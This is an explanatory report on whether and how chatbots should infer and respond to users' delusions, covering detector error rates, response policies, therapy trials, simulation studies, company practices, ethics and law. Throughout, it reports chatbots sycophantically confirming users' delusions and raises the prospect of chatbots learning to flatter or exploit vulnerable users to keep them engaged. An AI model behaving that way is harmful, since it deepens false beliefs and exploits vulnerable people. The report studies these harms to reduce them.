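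Suppose reviewers looked at all 20,616 flags in the earlier example. If they correctly confirmed 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, they would send 567 justified alerts and 999 mistaken ones. The share of correct alerts would rise from 3% to 36%, provided that whatever caused the detector's errors didn't also mislead the reviewers. But for 900 million users, they would have to read more than 18 million flagged cases a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team was already unable to keep up with disturbing content.

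A company could also look for harmful replies instead of vulnerable users. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Sycophantic replies are far more common than psychosis, and made up more than 70% of the chatbot messages in Moore and colleagues' logs. Even if only one reply in ten were sycophantic, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would be correct in about 83% of the cases it flagged. It would only have to classify the chatbot's text, without inferring the user's mental state.

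The argument that mistaken flags do little harm also weakens the case for detecting vulnerable users at all. If a response is so harmless that 32 people can receive it by mistake for every one who needs it, the company could consider giving it to everyone, including the people its detector would miss.

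## Should a chatbot respond differently to users who seem at risk?

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old patient who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission" and who avoided drinking water for fear of "dissolving the messages". Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that patients in earlier decades thought the radio or television was sending them messages. Suppose a user with a similar idea types, "The newsreader keeps repeating things I said at home. The news is sending me messages." A very sycophantic chatbot might offer to decode the messages. A company that wants a better reply can choose from three broad policies.

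### Three policies for one message

Under the first policy, the company makes its chatbot less sycophantic for everyone. The chatbot tells this user, as it would anyone else, that the experience sounds frightening, that newsreaders can't hear him, and that common phrases turn up everywhere.

Under the second approach, the chatbot changes its replies when the current conversation shows warning signs. It stops discussing what the messages might mean, asks the user how he has been sleeping, and suggests that he talk to someone he trusts.

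Under the third, the company infers from months of chats that he is delusion-prone. The chatbot is then always more cautious with him, even when he asks about something unrelated.

| Policy | What the company needs to know | Cost of unneeded caution | Cost of missing someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy for everyone | Nothing about the user | Many people get a little pushback they didn't need | Nobody is left out, but the reply may be too weak for someone who is ill |
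| Respond to warning signs | Whether this message is sincere and possibly delusional | One awkward conversation | The user gets the ordinary reply |
| Respond to an inferred trait | A lasting disposition, from a record of many conversations | Every later conversation is affected until someone corrects the record | A low-scoring user may get too little caution in a crisis |

A company can combine these policies, and the first makes mistakes under the other two less harmful. If the ordinary reply is already sensible, a user the detector misses still gets a sensible reply.

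### What would a trait add to the reply?

In this example, knowing the user's cognitive traits would add very little, because he has already said what he believes. It could matter more if he had written something ambiguous, such as "Funny how the news always knows what I'm thinking," which most people write as a joke.

Suppose one in ten of them means it literally, which gives odds of 1 to 9 (all the numbers here are invented). If a high delusion-proneness score, inferred from a year of stored conversations, is three times as common among those who mean it, a high score raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The chatbot could instead ask the user whether he means it literally. If a "yes" is 30 times as common among those who do, that answer raises the odds to 30 to 9, or 77%, so it is more informative than the score. But some people won't answer honestly. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe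 their patient as guarded, and a trait inferred from earlier chats would be more useful with someone like him.

A chatbot could also use a person's traits to decide how to reply. Someone who jumps to conclusions might benefit from a suggestion to wait, and someone with a bias against disconfirmatory evidence might benefit from being asked what would change their mind. Matching replies to traits is only worthwhile if the reply that works best depends on the trait. Therapists have treated these habits of thought for years, and their trials provide some evidence on this.

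### What have therapies for these habits achieved?

Metacognitive training teaches people with psychosis about common thinking errors, such as jumping to conclusions and being overconfident, in about eight to ten modules. Therapists discuss these errors before the patient's own delusions because this is less confrontational. Penney, Sauvé and colleagues (2022), in *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis*, pooled 40 reports with 1,816 participants. The training was associated with a medium-to-large improvement in delusions (g = 0.69), and patients in randomized trials kept their gains for up to a year.

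The thinking errors themselves improved much less (g = 0.16), consistent with Samson and colleagues' findings. There were also signs that studies with disappointing results on these errors had gone unpublished.

The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. Meinhart, Sauvé and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, reviewed the existing meta-analyses and rated none of them moderate or high in quality, though they found a similar average effect on delusions (g = 0.64). Steffen Moritz, who helped develop the training, is a coauthor of both reviews, although he took no part in selecting or analyzing the studies for the first.

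#### SlowMo

SlowMo is a therapy for paranoia that teaches people to notice fast thinking and slow down. It consists of eight individual sessions with a psychologist, supported by a phone app and a program on a touchscreen laptop. *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (Garety, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 361 people with psychosis and lasting, distressing paranoia to usual care with or without SlowMo.

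The trial found no significant effect on its primary outcome. After 24 weeks, the SlowMo group averaged 81.7 on a paranoia questionnaire that runs from 32 to 160, and the usual-care group averaged 86.3. The adjusted difference was 5.3 points (0.20 standard deviations, p = 0.06), about half of what the trial was designed to detect. The same questionnaire showed a significant difference in SlowMo's favor at 12 weeks (0.30 standard deviations). At 24 weeks, assessors who were not supposed to know who had received the therapy rated the SlowMo group's delusions as less severe (0.50 standard deviations).

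The benefit was less consistent for ideas of reference, the sense that ordinary events refer to oneself, as with the user who believes the news is sending them messages. SlowMo made no significant difference to assessors' ratings of such ideas at 12 weeks (0.10) and a small difference at 24 weeks (0.24).

The therapy made people more willing to doubt their beliefs. At 24 weeks, patients in the SlowMo group put the chance that they were mistaken at 45% on average, compared with 38% in the other group. This change statistically accounted for around half of the improvement in paranoia. A reduction in worry, which the therapy didn't directly target, also accounted for around half, and the two effects may overlap. Jumping to conclusions hardly changed, and only one of eight comparisons on the beads task was statistically significant.

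#### Did the therapies suit some people better than others?

Garety and colleagues tested whether patients' symptoms and cognitive abilities changed how much SlowMo helped them. They found no differences on the paranoia questionnaire. They found two on another measure, but thought these could be due to chance. Penney and colleagues found that the benefit of metacognitive training did not reliably differ by age, sex, medication or length of illness, but they did not examine reasoning habits. They mention one trial in which people with low self-esteem, poor quality of life or social anxiety seemed to benefit most.

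These findings don't support matching the reply to a person's reasoning habits, but they don't rule it out. A trial of 361 people would probably miss an interaction half as large as its largest average effect. The participants were also all patients, so the trials can't show whether delusion-prone people need different treatment from everyone else.

### What could a chatbot borrow?

A chatbot could use several of these techniques without knowing anything about a user's traits. It could first ask the man how sure he is, from 0 to 100, that the newsreader is talking to him. Moritz, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, report that later versions of the training focused more on people's confidence in their decisions. The chatbot could then suggest waiting a day before acting on any message, and ask him what else might explain the match. For example, the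 phrase may be common, and he may not have noticed the hundreds of sentences that matched nothing. Finally, it could ask what he would expect to hear if the news were not about him.

The last question may be the most useful. In the SlowMo trial, patients became more willing to say they might be mistaken, but were not significantly more likely to have an alternative explanation for their experiences (54% at 24 weeks, compared with 52% in the usual-care group). A chatbot might therefore help more by asking a question that leads the user to doubt the idea than by listing other explanations.

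SlowMo therapists personalized their work based on what patients told them. *SlowMo therapy, a new digital blended therapy for fear of harm* describes the "safer thoughts" that 140 patients developed to counter their worries. About 76% of them had at least one safer thought that offered a specific alternative to a worry, and 85% had a more general coping thought. A chatbot could similarly personalize its replies based on what the user says in the current conversation.

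The therapies' effects may not carry over to a chatbot. Doctoral-level psychologists delivered SlowMo in sessions that averaged 75 minutes, and supervisors reviewed recordings of the sessions each week. The usual-care group got no extra time with a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention alone. The patients had also agreed to have therapy for a fear that distressed them, whereas the man who writes about the news may want help decoding it.

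The software could not replace the psychologist. Even with a therapist encouraging them, only 100 of 140 patients met the criterion for having used the phone app, which was opening its home screen at least once after three or more sessions. A therapist can also see that a question has upset someone and change course, while a chatbot can judge only from the person's next message.

### Which instructions worked in simulated conversations?

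Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, compared several ways of making a chatbot respond more safely to delusions. They used 40 real cases to create 30 fictional users with beliefs about sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI or a spiritual mission. A language model played each user over 16 turns, in which the user became more distressed and finally mentioned self-harm or harm to others. In matching conversations, the same users were equally distressed but had no delusions.

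When the chatbots had no special instructions, the choice of model mattered most. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53% to 61%.

The weaker models could usually detect a user's distress but often failed to act on it if the user was also deluded. OLMo-3-7B, for example, suggested professional or other support at least once during the most dangerous phase of 66% of conversations without delusions, but only 22% of those with delusions.

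Aquilina and colleagues then gave the four weaker models different instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| A fixed safety prompt for every conversation | More suggestions of support; no significant reduction in confirmed delusions |
| Assess the user's distress, then reply | Less enabling of harm, but only when the user wasn't deluded |
| Assess whether the user is deluded, then reply | No significant reduction in confirmed delusions |
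| Assess whether the user is deluded, write advice on how to respond, then reply | Significantly fewer confirmed delusions |
| Summarize the conversation, then reply | Fewer suggestions of support, and apparently more confirmed delusions |

The fixed safety prompt resembles the first policy, and the assessments resemble the second. The only method that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions was checking for delusions and then writing advice (odds ratio 0.40 for its additional effect in delusional conversations). But the fixed prompt's corresponding ratio was 0.60, and the published p-values suggest that the difference between the two could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the second policy works better than the first.

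The second policy also depends on recognizing delusions, and some of the models did this badly. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged the user as deluded in 62% of turns without a delusion, while OLMo-3-7B missed the delusion in 80% of turns that had one.

None of the instructions used a trait, but the result for summaries suggests a risk in the third policy. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that summaries did harm because they repeated the delusion to the model just before it replied. A stored note that a user "believes the news sends him messages" might have the same effect unless it also included instructions for how to respond.

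The simulated users had no persecutory delusions, and the researchers measured only the chatbots' replies. The conversations also diverged as the simulated users reacted to different replies, which may explain some of the differences between instructions.

### What do companies do now?

OpenAI mostly combines the first two policies. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message and switches models only temporarily. This approach follows the second policy almost exactly.

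In October 2025 OpenAI described an update that trained ChatGPT's default model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs and to recognize distress. In one sample reply, the model acknowledges the fear of a user who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts, then tells him, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a relative.

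OpenAI reports three measures of the update's effect on conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations in real use | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard test conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 92% of replies met the guidelines, up from 27% |
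| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |

Failures in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, which is much larger than the 65% reduction in real use. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 65% is a better guide to what users experienced. But it measures compliance with OpenAI's own guidelines and doesn't show how often the earlier model failed. None of the three results shows whether users became less convinced of false beliefs. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions early independent analyses that suggested the update still carried risks.

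Outside tests show uneven progress. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the real conversation histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content, such as endorsing the user's delusion, was 15.6%, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of relationship-building content, such as expressing romantic affection, was 27.0%, about twice that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Companies have released newer models since. In December 2025, Anthropic described a similar way of testing its own models.

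The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 are a step toward the third policy because they carry information from one conversation to another, although they are temporary and record recent events rather than a lasting trait. In tests with several conversations, they improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies.

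#### Breaks and human help

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. These reminders depend only on session length, so OpenAI doesn't have to judge anyone's mental state. Its October announcement gives no figures on whether they work. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that chatbots also prompt users to sleep, which might help a manic user at four in the morning but would annoy a nurse on a night shift.

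Handing a conversation over to a person is harder. ChatGPT gives users crisis-line numbers, but users have to make the call themselves. Trusted Contact alerts cover only possible self-harm, so the man's message about the news wouldn't trigger one. Alerts can also fail, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of this happening with teenage users.

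### Could caution make things worse?

A user told he is wrong may leave for a chatbot that agrees with him. Clinicians have the same worry about patients. The guidance Aquilina and colleagues cite recommends acknowledging a person's distress without endorsing the belief behind it, and avoiding blunt confrontation. By that standard, OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft is rather blunt about the belief, though it is kind about the fear.

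The simulations suggest that a chatbot can be warm without agreeing. When weaker models had repeatedly accepted a deluded user's premises, they were less likely to suggest support (r = −0.44), while in conversations without delusions the correlation was weakly positive (r = 0.26). Repeated emotional validation was also associated with fewer suggestions of support, but equally so in both kinds of conversation. The two safest models differed in tone. In sample exchanges with deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 out of 2 for dismissing emotions, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. But simulated users can't switch to a more agreeable chatbot, so these results don't show which approach would keep a real person talking.

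Visible caution could also feed paranoia. A user who already thinks the news is watching him may take a sudden change in the chatbot's tone as further proof. Turley's statement about switching models was a response to "strong reactions" from users, most of whom were presumably not paranoid. Olisaeloka and colleagues want companies to explain when and why safeguards come on. An explanation would probably reassure most people, and hiding the change would be worse for a suspicious user who later found out.

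The first policy largely avoids this problem because the chatbot behaves the same way from the start, so there is no change to notice. The third policy makes the problem worst because the company would be keeping a record of how the man's mind worked, as he might suspect.

### Do general fixes make traits unnecessary?

The case for ignoring users' cognitive traits is fairly strong. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, two models rarely confirmed delusions even though they were told nothing about the user. The therapy trials found no good evidence that people with different reasoning habits need different treatment. And if a user writes that the news is sending him messages, that is already a reason for the chatbot to be careful, whatever his traits.

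Reducing sycophancy won't be enough on its own, however. Because of the self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues measured, a chatbot that never flattered anyone could still keep building on a mistake it made 50 messages earlier. Long histories are a problem for newer models too. In *DelusionEval*, adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points. A company could address this without knowing the user's traits, for example by having a second model check long conversations without treating the chatbot's earlier replies as true.

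The best remaining argument for using traits is that a chatbot could act on them before any message looks alarming. A delusion-prone user might spend weeks on a harmless-looking theory, and a more skeptical chatbot could help before the theory became a delusion. To test this, researchers could ask volunteers to complete the PDI and then randomly assign them to a chatbot that follows the first two policies or to one that also uses their PDI score. If the second chatbot didn't leave high scorers with fewer or weaker false beliefs, even with an actual questionnaire score, a company would have little reason to infer the trait from people's chats.

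## Is it ethical and lawful to infer a user's mental state?

Suppose a detector flags two people for possible psychosis. One is a man, correctly flagged, who believes the newsreader is sending him messages. The other is a woman who tells a chatbot night after night that her former husband is following her. He really is, so the flag is false. The company can't tell which of its flags are false, so any argument about inferring mental states has to apply to both people.

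### The case for inference

One argument is that a company has a duty of care once it can see warning signs, much as a bartender should stop serving a customer who can no longer stand. Olisaeloka and colleagues argue that some combinations of vulnerability, heavy use and chatbot design create "foreseeable risk conditions", and that the resulting harm is preventable. The company's duty is stronger than a bystander's because its own product may be worsening the user's condition.

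This argument is persuasive for the man. He typed the warning sign himself, and the chatbot has to interpret his message to answer it. Treating it as an ordinary remark about television is also an interpretation. The woman is in danger too, but she needs advice about stalking, and a gentle reply about sleep and stress could leave her less safe. A duty of care therefore includes finding out what is wrong before acting on a flag.

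The other argument is that the harms are severe, even if rare. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention a man whose paranoia had worsened as he talked to an AI, and who allegedly killed his mother and then himself. A small chance of preventing such deaths could justify many unnecessary precautions. But the precautions have to work, and some can also do severe harm. If the company sends police to the woman's home, severity is no longer a clear reason to infer her mental state.

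### The case against

The man told a chatbot about the newsreader but didn't tell it that he might have a psychotic illness. By inferring this, the company creates information more sensitive than what he chose to share. The woman's privacy suffers even though the inference about her is wrong. If her divorce went to court and her former husband's lawyers obtained her chat records, a note reading "possible persecutory delusion" could help the man who is stalking her.

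Neither of them has meaningfully consented, since few people expect a general-purpose chatbot to assess their sanity. The company could ask the woman for consent now. Asking the man is harder because his delusion may affect how he weighs the request, and the request may alarm him. It would have been better to ask him while he was well.

A label can also change how other people treat someone. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the legal scholar Mason Marks writes that doctors might withhold painkillers from people whom an algorithm wrongly identifies as suicidal, or hospitalize them unnecessarily. Doctors might follow even a prediction they doubted, for fear of a malpractice suit. Greg Simon, who studies suicide prediction, compares a false alarm to a mistaken blind-spot warning in a car, which delays the driver by a few seconds. Marks accepts the comparison for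 mild responses, such as a referral to counseling, but not for hospitalization or a police visit. Even a correct label could hurt the person labeled if an employer or insurer learned of it.

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. It is easier to defend for the man, because psychosis may be leading him to make choices he wouldn't make when well. Still, a strange belief about the news doesn't show that he can't manage his own life. The woman's judgment is sound, so this defense doesn't apply to her.

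Inferring users' mental states could also make them less candid, even those the detector never flags. Marks notes that patients with suicidal thoughts may already hide them for fear of forced treatment. If the man expected the company to report him, he might stop mentioning the newsreader, and the company would lose its best evidence that he was ill. The woman might stop asking for help with a real stalker. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect for chatbots, but it probably depends on what users think happens after a flag.

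The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. Once a system has marked the woman as possibly deluded, her photograph of his car outside her house can look like another symptom. The man can suffer the same injustice even though the system flagged him correctly. If he says that a relative has stolen money from him, his belief about the newsreader does not justify dismissing the accusation.

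### What happens after the flag?

Most of these objections become stronger or weaker depending on what the company does next.

| Company's action | Effect on the man | Effect on the woman | Chance to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its replies in one conversation | He gets no help decoding the news | She gets a reply that misses the point | She can explain in her next message |
| Stores a risk label | He gets careful replies before he says anything alarming | She gets skeptical replies for months | Only if she knows about the label |
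| Restricts the account | He loses a source of encouragement, and perhaps of company | She loses advice and her record of incidents | She can appeal, but this takes time |
| Reports to a third party | He may get treatment sooner, or a frightening visit from the police | She has to convince strangers that she is sane | Nobody can take the report back |

Adjusting a reply to a user's inferred mental state needs little justification, because the company keeps no new record and the user can object immediately. Storing a label for that state is much harder to justify without consent, an expiry date and a way for the user to see it. Before restricting an account, a company should at least tell the user why and have a person hear any appeal.

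Reporting someone without permission is defensible only when life is in immediate danger. The man's message about the newsreader doesn't meet that standard, but it might if he added that he had stopped drinking water to protect the messages. The choice of recipient is also risky. If the woman had named her husband as her emergency contact before they separated, the alert would go to him.

### Facebook's suicide detection

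Facebook has been making this kind of inference since March 2017, when it announced that it was using AI to find posts by people who might be suicidal. That November, Rosen (2017) announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the system would expand outside the United States, except in the European Union. He said it had led to more than 100 wellness checks in a month, with police or other first responders visiting people to see whether they were safe.

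According to Marks, Facebook's engineers first tried searching for key phrases, but this picked up jokes about wanting to die because of homework. They then trained a model on posts reported by worried users and on Facebook reviewers' decisions about them. The model also used replies to a post, such as "Are you ok?" A human reviewer checked what the model found. Facebook's *Under the hood* acknowledged that the model didn't catch every suicidal post.

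Marks objects that a model trained this way may learn what friends and moderators find worrying, not who will attempt suicide. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a 2026 review, also distinguishes recognizing suicidal language from predicting an attempt. A psychosis detector trained on reviewers' judgments would have a similar problem, since reviewers might find the woman's story as strange as the man's.

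#### Consent and missing results

In a paper that CBS News covered in 2019, the biostatistician Ian Barnett and John Torous argued that Facebook should follow the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. A Facebook engineer quoted by New Atlas replied to such concerns, "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis." But Instagram, which Facebook owns, later saw a legal risk. Its European policy director said regulators might consider a reviewer's decision to send someone help a "mental health assessment", according to LBC's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* (2020).

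Barnett and Torous also proposed that Facebook monitor users more, keeping a separate, continually updated model of each one. This might reduce mistakes about people who always write dramatically. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), Marks called the idea overly invasive and probably ineffective. It would essentially apply the stored risk label to every user, including those who have never seemed unwell.

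The most serious gap was the lack of outcome data. Facebook had initiated at least 3,500 wellness checks by late 2018, but when Marks asked what had happened to the people involved, a spokeswoman said the company usually didn't know because first responders keep that information confidential. Without it, Facebook couldn't count its false alarms or show that it had saved lives. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2022 review, concluded that large, well-designed studies were still needed to find out whether such systems reduce suicides.

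Some flags have clearly been correct. OECD's *Meta AI Suicide Alert Enables Police to Prevent Suicide in Meerut* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes police in India reaching a 25-year-old man within eight minutes of an alert. We can't tell from one rescue how many other visits were unnecessary or how they affected the people visited.

A police visit can end in a death. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites a count of 1,362 people with mental health problems killed by American police between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of everyone they killed. That count covers every kind of encounter, so it doesn't give the risk of a single wellness check. Marks describes several of these killings, including one of a man with schizophrenia whose mother had asked the police to take him to a hospital. That case began with a family's call, not a Facebook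 alert, but officers sent because of an algorithm may react the same way.

#### What Facebook did next

In November 2020, Facebook and Instagram brought part of the system to the European Union. Mosseri (2020) explains in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that the software could hide or delete posts but couldn't send them to human reviewers. In April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator, the company added human review in the UK, but not in the EU. In the EU, software could still remove a distressed person's post, but a reviewer could put that person in touch with help only if another user reported the post.

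The company, now called Meta, has since extended the approach to its chatbot. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that the company made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year and is building the ability to make them based on conversations with Meta AI. Meta already alerts parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with the chatbot. Staff review every flagged chat, but Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. Although the program began nine years earlier, the announcement doesn't report any outcomes of the 19,000 referrals.

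### Age prediction and appeals

OpenAI already infers one lasting characteristic of ChatGPT users, which is whether they are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the person is active and what age they gave, and its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss. If the system predicts a user may be a minor, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer version. A prediction can change over time and can override the birth date a user gave.

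Some adults end up with the restrictions meant for teenagers, and neither of OpenAI's descriptions gives an error rate. OpenAI emails adults whose accounts it has restricted, and they can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who resent having to give up more privacy to correct the mistake.

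A company that inferred mental states could copy some of this process by telling users about the inference, keeping their accounts working and letting them object. But an age appeal works because a birth date settles the question, and there is no similar document to prove that someone isn't deluded. The woman could send police reports about her former husband, or a psychiatrist's letter, but these would reveal far more about her than a selfie would, all to correct the company's mistake. The man might appeal just as sincerely, because people with delusions usually believe them. Appeals about mental states would need a trained person to judge each case, and that person could also be wrong.

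### Using the same inference to hold or persuade people

If a company inferred that a user readily trusted chatbots, it could protect that person by making its chatbot more careful, or exploit them by making it more flattering so that they kept paying. Advertisers, political campaigns and fraudsters would also have uses for a list of such people.

A chatbot trained to keep people talking may learn to flatter those who respond most to flattery, even if its developers never intended this and it never explicitly labels those users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found five conceptual papers that raised manipulation or deception as a risk, whether from deliberate programming or as a side effect of training. Some noted that a chatbot could use weaknesses the user had disclosed. These papers don't measure how often this happens.

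Both correct and false flags carry this risk. The man's delusion might make him easy to exploit. The woman isn't deluded, but she is frightened, and a seller of security equipment would pay to reach her.

Selling the inferences would create similar problems. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) notes that most companies that predict suicide fall outside HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, and could pass their predictions to advertisers, data brokers or insurers. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* lists workplace surveillance and malicious profiling as possible misuses of tools that infer personality traits from text. An *Addendum* to a study on using Twitter posts to screen for autism reports that the researchers deleted their data and models because they had not obtained explicit consent. They were also worried that insurers, colleges or governments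 might misuse such models.

Deletion isn't an option for a company that needs a working detector, but the company could keep the output away from its advertising, sales and user retention teams and let outsiders check that it does. Marks recommends similar limits for suicide predictions, as well as a clear way to opt out and independent committees to monitor safety. A warning sign that the chatbot uses in one conversation and then discards is much harder to misuse than a stored score.

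### The law in late 2026

#### European data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines health data to include information about a person's mental health. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing such data unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it, and in 2023 that the prohibition applies whether or not the deduced fact is correct. A flag for possible psychosis is therefore very likely health data for both the man and the woman. A delusion-proneness score is less clearly health data, because healthy people have the trait too, but a company that used the score to estimate the risk of illness would probably be processing health data.

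The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which users don't give just by accepting the terms of service. Another covers a person's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is hard to argue about someone who is typing replies. Others cover care by health professionals and purposes of substantial public interest under EU or national law. There is no exception for a company's "legitimate interests", a common basis for using ordinary personal data.

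Article 9 also applies to the inference, even if the company never stores it. Adjusting a reply within one conversation could therefore need one of the article's exceptions, although it is the easiest response to defend ethically. Other articles give users the right to see their data and correct errors, and limit fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Locking an account because of an automated psychosis flag could be such a decision.

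The EU is considering changes to these rules but hasn't adopted any. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on a position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop and operate AI, and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) discusses a proposed exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI training. This exception wouldn't obviously help a company that set out to infer someone's mental health.

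#### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" to distort their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that infers a vulnerability to protect someone doesn't break this ban, because it isn't exploiting the vulnerability. A lasting psychotic illness could count as a disability. High delusion-proneness in a healthy person probably wouldn't, but Article 5 also bans harmful manipulative and deceptive techniques, whether or not the victim is vulnerable.

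The Act's rules on emotion recognition offer little protection here because they apply only to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric, but not the content of what they write. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. These rules would not cover a system that detects delusions from the text of chat messages, but they could cover one that detects agitation from a user's voice.

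The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act delay some requirements and add restrictions on sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the amendments keep the law's main provisions.

#### American state laws

Several American states require companies to look for signs of crisis in users. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that since November 2025, New York has required AI companion companies to have protocols for detecting users' suicidal ideation and self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington's law also covers eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.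 MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026.

The detection duties described for these four states don't mention delusions, so the man's message about the newsreader wouldn't trigger them unless he also seemed suicidal. According to Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don’t Forget I’m Not a Human*, users can sue under all three West Coast laws, but only California's requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. The threat of lawsuits probably encourages companies to flag too many people, though a hotline number is at least a mild response to a false flag. Someone is more likely to sue over a missed crisis than over an unwanted hotline number.

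Both states' laws require companies to publish their suicide protocols online, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). These protocols describe what a company intends to do, so they won't provide the kind of outcome data that Facebook lacked.

Other state laws limit what companies can do with an inference. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) treats health information inferred from other data as health data and restricts its use without consent. Later in 2026, states focused on children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports new limits on chatbot sessions, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) covers further restrictions. Such rules give companies another reason to infer users' ages.

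### What do people with experience of psychosis want?

People who have had psychosis have published little about whether a chatbot should infer it. The closest evidence concerns crisis services. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes the writer Leah Harris, who objected when the administrator of the American suicide hotline proposed locating callers automatically. She reported that people who had experienced crisis intervention feared this would "further entrench coercion". She was objecting to a system that could send help without the caller's agreement, which is most like a chatbot reporting a user to a third party. Her objection doesn't show what the same people would think of a chatbot replying more carefully.

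Allan Brooks, by contrast, wanted someone to notice, and asked ChatGPT to report his conversation to OpenAI. But he asked only after he had stopped believing, and he might have resented an intervention a week earlier. The two examples are consistent, because a person can welcome help they asked for and still fear help that others impose.

An advance statement is one way to respect both wishes. In psychiatry, people write one while well to say how they want others to treat them if they become ill. Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues proposed a digital form for chatbots in the early version of their review of press reports. The man with the newsreader delusion might write: "If I say the news is about me, don't discuss what it means. Remind me about last spring and suggest that I call my sister." The chatbot would then be following his own instructions, including his choice of warning sign and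 whom to call.

The woman could also benefit. If she had once been ill with different symptoms, she could list those and say that her fear of her former husband is not one of them. A detector could still misclassify her, but it could check its inference against her account.

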